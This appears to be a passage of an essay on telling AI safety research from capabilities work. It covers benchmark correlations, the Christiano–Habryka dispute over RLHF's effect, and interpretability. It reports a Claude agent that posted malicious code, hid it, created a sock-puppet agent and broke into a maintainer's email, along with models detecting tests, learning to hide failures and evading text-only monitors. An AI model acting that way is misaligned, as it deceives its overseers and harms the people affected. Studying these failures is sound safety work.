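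Ren and colleagues also conclude that "alignment theory", which derives research problems from imagined risks, is counterproductive and that measurement should replace it. That goes further than their evidence. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test that researchers borrowed for experiments on supervising models that have more information than their supervisors. Its correlation of 0.888 with general capabilities is a good reason to think it measures supervision badly, but doesn't show that supervision is itself a capability.

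### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation across models describes how existing models differ, but a funder usually wants to know what one technique would do to one model. Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on capability and 42, 52, 62 and 72 on truthfulness, which gives a correlation of 1. A new filter then adds 10 points to every model's truthfulness without changing capability. The correlation is still 1, although the filter improves only safety. A funder who refused all work scored on the truthfulness benchmark because of this correlation would have refused the filter. A funder could make the opposite mistake too, because a technique that raises the score on an uncorrelated benchmark might also make the model better at everything else.

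Rankings also don't show the size of a change. If the four models scored 42.0, 42.1, 42.2 and 42.3 on truthfulness, the correlation would again be 1, but larger models would hardly improve on smaller ones. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. To follow that advice, a researcher needs to know both whether safety rises with capability and how steeply. Ren and colleagues also examine how steeply it rises.

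They acknowledge, in discussing the Brier score, that a score can mislead when used to compare different models and still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model. But they doubt that researchers will keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. For instance, researchers who first tested whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers stopped doing so. This is a good reason to distrust the scores companies advertise, but it matters less to a funder, who can insist on a single-model comparison.

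Researchers could settle the matter by training the same model with and without the technique, using the same data and computation, and testing both versions for safety and capability. They have done this for some techniques. Adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on deliberately altered pictures, clearly reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary version of one standard network classifies about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but almost none when an attacker alters them. A version with adversarial training classifies about 63% of ordinary pictures and 29% of altered ones correctly.

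In a looser comparison of language models, Ren and colleagues found that chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, so tuning a model for conversation seems to make its confidence match its accuracy less closely. Developers apply several techniques at that stage, however, and nobody can tell from this figure which of them raised the error. No collection of single-technique comparisons seems to be as broad as Ren and colleagues' correlations.

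### What newer benchmark studies changed

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and confirmed that some safety tests mostly measure something else. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a similar problem with one half of BBQ, and complained that companies such as Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Two years later, a BBQ score is still often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

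The newer work also undermines the idea that whatever is left after removing capability must be safety. Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data for nine benchmarks that don't track capability. The three jailbreak tests agree closely with each other, but many of the other pairs have very low correlations. Safety therefore looks like several separate properties, whereas general capability is close to a single one, at least in these tests.

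Tests of agents, which are models that act by using software tools, have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three such tests. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model gets credit for every step it fails to complete, whether it refused or lacked the ability. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest score on AgentHarm. But on R-Judge, where a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

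R-Judge has a flaw of its own. Its main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, though the program has no idea which records are unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can suggest that safety and capability conflict. More capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between general ability and safety across models, with a correlation of about 0.10. It measured ability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier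 version of these ratings as a test of alignment.

### A small model that people preferred

People's votes can measure both alignment and ability partly because of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's preferences. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published the modern version in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula, by training it on about 900 human judgements of which of two clips looked more like a backflip. Christiano regarded this as alignment research because the simplest plausible way to make a system do what people want is to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements.

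When developers apply the method to language models, they usually reward an answer according to

r(answer) − β · ln( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and p_old and p_new are the trained model's probabilities of giving the answer before and after training. The second term penalises answers that the original model would rarely have given, since some of these score well only because the reward model has a flaw. If β is 0.5, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.5 × ln(20), or about 1.5 points.

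In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

By one measure, an alignment technique improved a model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But it didn't give the small model the large one's knowledge. RLHF even made the models worse at some standard language tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF therefore added little capability, or took some away, if capability means performance on general tests, but it added an enormous amount if capability means usefulness to a customer.

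OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Some people who were worried about AI risk concluded that RLHF had brought more money and companies into a dangerous race.

### Christiano's defence, in weeks

Christiano replied to them in early 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use many of the same parts as RLHF. He also thought keeping models unhelpful would only hide how powerful they were becoming, so that people would realise it later and rush to catch up.

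He accepted that RLHF makes AI more profitable, but thought the effect was small because other companies would have adopted it anyway and simpler methods worked nearly as well. His rough guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

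Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment and would bring advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of its release at 1 to 4 weeks. They disagreed more about RLHF's share of the effect. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks by his estimate. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero.

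The commenters looked for natural experiments. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. This is weaker evidence for his side than it seems, because the older version also depended on human ratings, so the comparison measures the value of reinforcement learning rather than of human feedback as a whole. OpenAI may also have trained the two versions on different data.

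Habryka's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed its first users by insulting and threatening them. He believed it was built without RLHF and thought its behaviour made it commercially useless. But this account of its training was another commenter's guess, and a third commenter thought Microsoft had just used poor examples.

Two counterfactuals would settle the dispute. The first is how many people would use a chatbot trained by imitation compared with one trained by RLHF, if both had the same underlying model, the same chat window and equally good data. Ouyang and colleagues tested part of this and found that people preferred RLHF to imitation alone in models of the same size, but preferring one answer to another is very different from subscribing to a product. The second is when somebody else would have released a comparable chatbot if safety researchers had not worked on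 RLHF. No one has measured that, and the estimates in weeks are informed guesses.

When a commenter raised the possibility that others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano answered that getting it sooner still mattered. His defence therefore depends on what safety researchers did with the head start. He conceded that he had expected the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models, and had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by waiting for others to develop RLHF.

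### Learning to please the grader

Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much more pessimistic account in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping. Suppose raters give 5 points to a report that admits a failed test and 8 to one that hides the failure well. Training on those ratings teaches the model to hide failures, and a more capable model will do so more effectively.

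His example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is strong evidence that an agent may pursue a goal by means its developers would forbid. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because it doesn't show which stage of training led to the behaviour, and developers also train agents on tasks that software grades automatically.

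*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said in another lecture that models can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, a model might behave well on a benchmark but not in use. Comparing a model with and without a safety technique would also be less informative, because the technique might have taught the model to recognise tests.

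This is consistent with what Christiano wrote in 2023, when he expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble and wanted researchers to study this kind of failure. But it lowers any estimate of what the head start achieved. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, and he gave no current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

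He also wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The people enforcing a pause would have to decide which research to stop, and they would face the same problem as NSF's reviewers. For example, a better grader makes it harder for a model to cheat, but companies also use graders to train more capable models.

### Looking inside models

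Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Arguments about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have therefore relied more on examples. In "Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?" (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that understanding how networks work would make it easier to design better ones. They thought the question had no general answer, and recommended showing work with obvious uses for capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Others were less worried because they couldn't think of a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability.

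One old example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to picture what each layer of an image classifier responds to and tried it on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. The pictures showed that the first layers were missing some detail because their detectors were too large and moved across the image in overly long steps. Zeiler and Fergus reduced both, and the error rate of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

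In a more recent case, researchers at Anthropic found components in Transformer language models, called induction heads, that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. At the end of 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford used this finding to diagnose a rival type of network, whose computation grows much more slowly with the length of the text than a Transformer's. They gave it small recall exercises, such as reading "red 4, blue 7, red" and answering "4". Existing versions did badly, so they designed a layer called H3 that could do them.

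They scored the result by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A network made of H3 layers came within 0.4 of a Transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0. An interpretability finding from a safety-minded company had helped other people design a more efficient architecture within months, as the cautious side had feared.

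Both cases show how the designers got their ideas, but not that they needed interpretability. In 2014 another team built a very successful image classifier with even smaller detectors, largely by trying deeper and deeper networks. Researchers had been testing networks on similar recall exercises since at least 2016, before anyone had described induction heads. A proper test would give the same design problem to two groups of equally good researchers, let only one group see the interpretability results, and compare the models they produce. AI agents might now make this experiment affordable, but nobody appears to have run it.

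Interpretability researchers have meanwhile moved closer to immediate safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving particular problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim to explain fully how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

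One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that only reads the text may miss a plan to misbehave. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate misconduct by its own models, including an incident during testing by the UK institute, apparently the one Christiano described. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

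*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns the list of numbers inside a network into a sentence, and a second tries to recover the numbers from the sentence alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the sentence has to carry information about what the network was doing. Researchers used the tool to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

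That experiment measures the tool's benefit to safety by comparing results with and without it, as the dispute requires, but nobody has yet measured its effect on capability. A monitor for one company's model is little use to someone designing a new architecture, so the change of priorities probably reduces the risk that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. But Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, and anyone who can do that reliably will be better at training models for any other purpose.

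### What a funder or an author can infer

A funder can use a benchmark's correlation with capability to decide what evidence to request. If an applicant plans to improve a TruthfulQA score, the proposal should include a comparison of the same model with and without the technique, capability tests for both versions, and preferably more than one model size. A small table of the results is enough to let readers compare, for example, a 6-point rise in truthfulness with a 0.2-point rise in general accuracy, whether the author calls the work safety or capabilities. Authors should run and report these tests even when the correlation is low, because a low correlation doesn't establish what the benchmark measures or how the technique affects the rest of the model.

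A funder would be wise to assume that companies will adopt techniques like RLHF that make models easier to use, and that capability tests will miss most of the effect. The funder then has to guess how much sooner the technique will arrive and what safety researchers will do with the extra time. Speeding up progress by four days would do little harm compared with the benefit of a year's head start on a harder problem, but eight weeks would be a lot to give up for a head start that nobody can use yet. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about these quantities by a factor of ten or more, so a funder should be wary of any grant that looks good only under estimates at one end of that range.

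In interpretability, how broadly a result applies is a better guide to its effect on capabilities than the name of the field. A finding about how all Transformers recall earlier words is useful to anyone who designs networks, and researchers could reasonably show it to a few outside experts before publishing. A tool for checking whether one model has detected that it is being tested is much less useful to a rival designer, and delaying its publication would mostly hurt people who want to check their own models.
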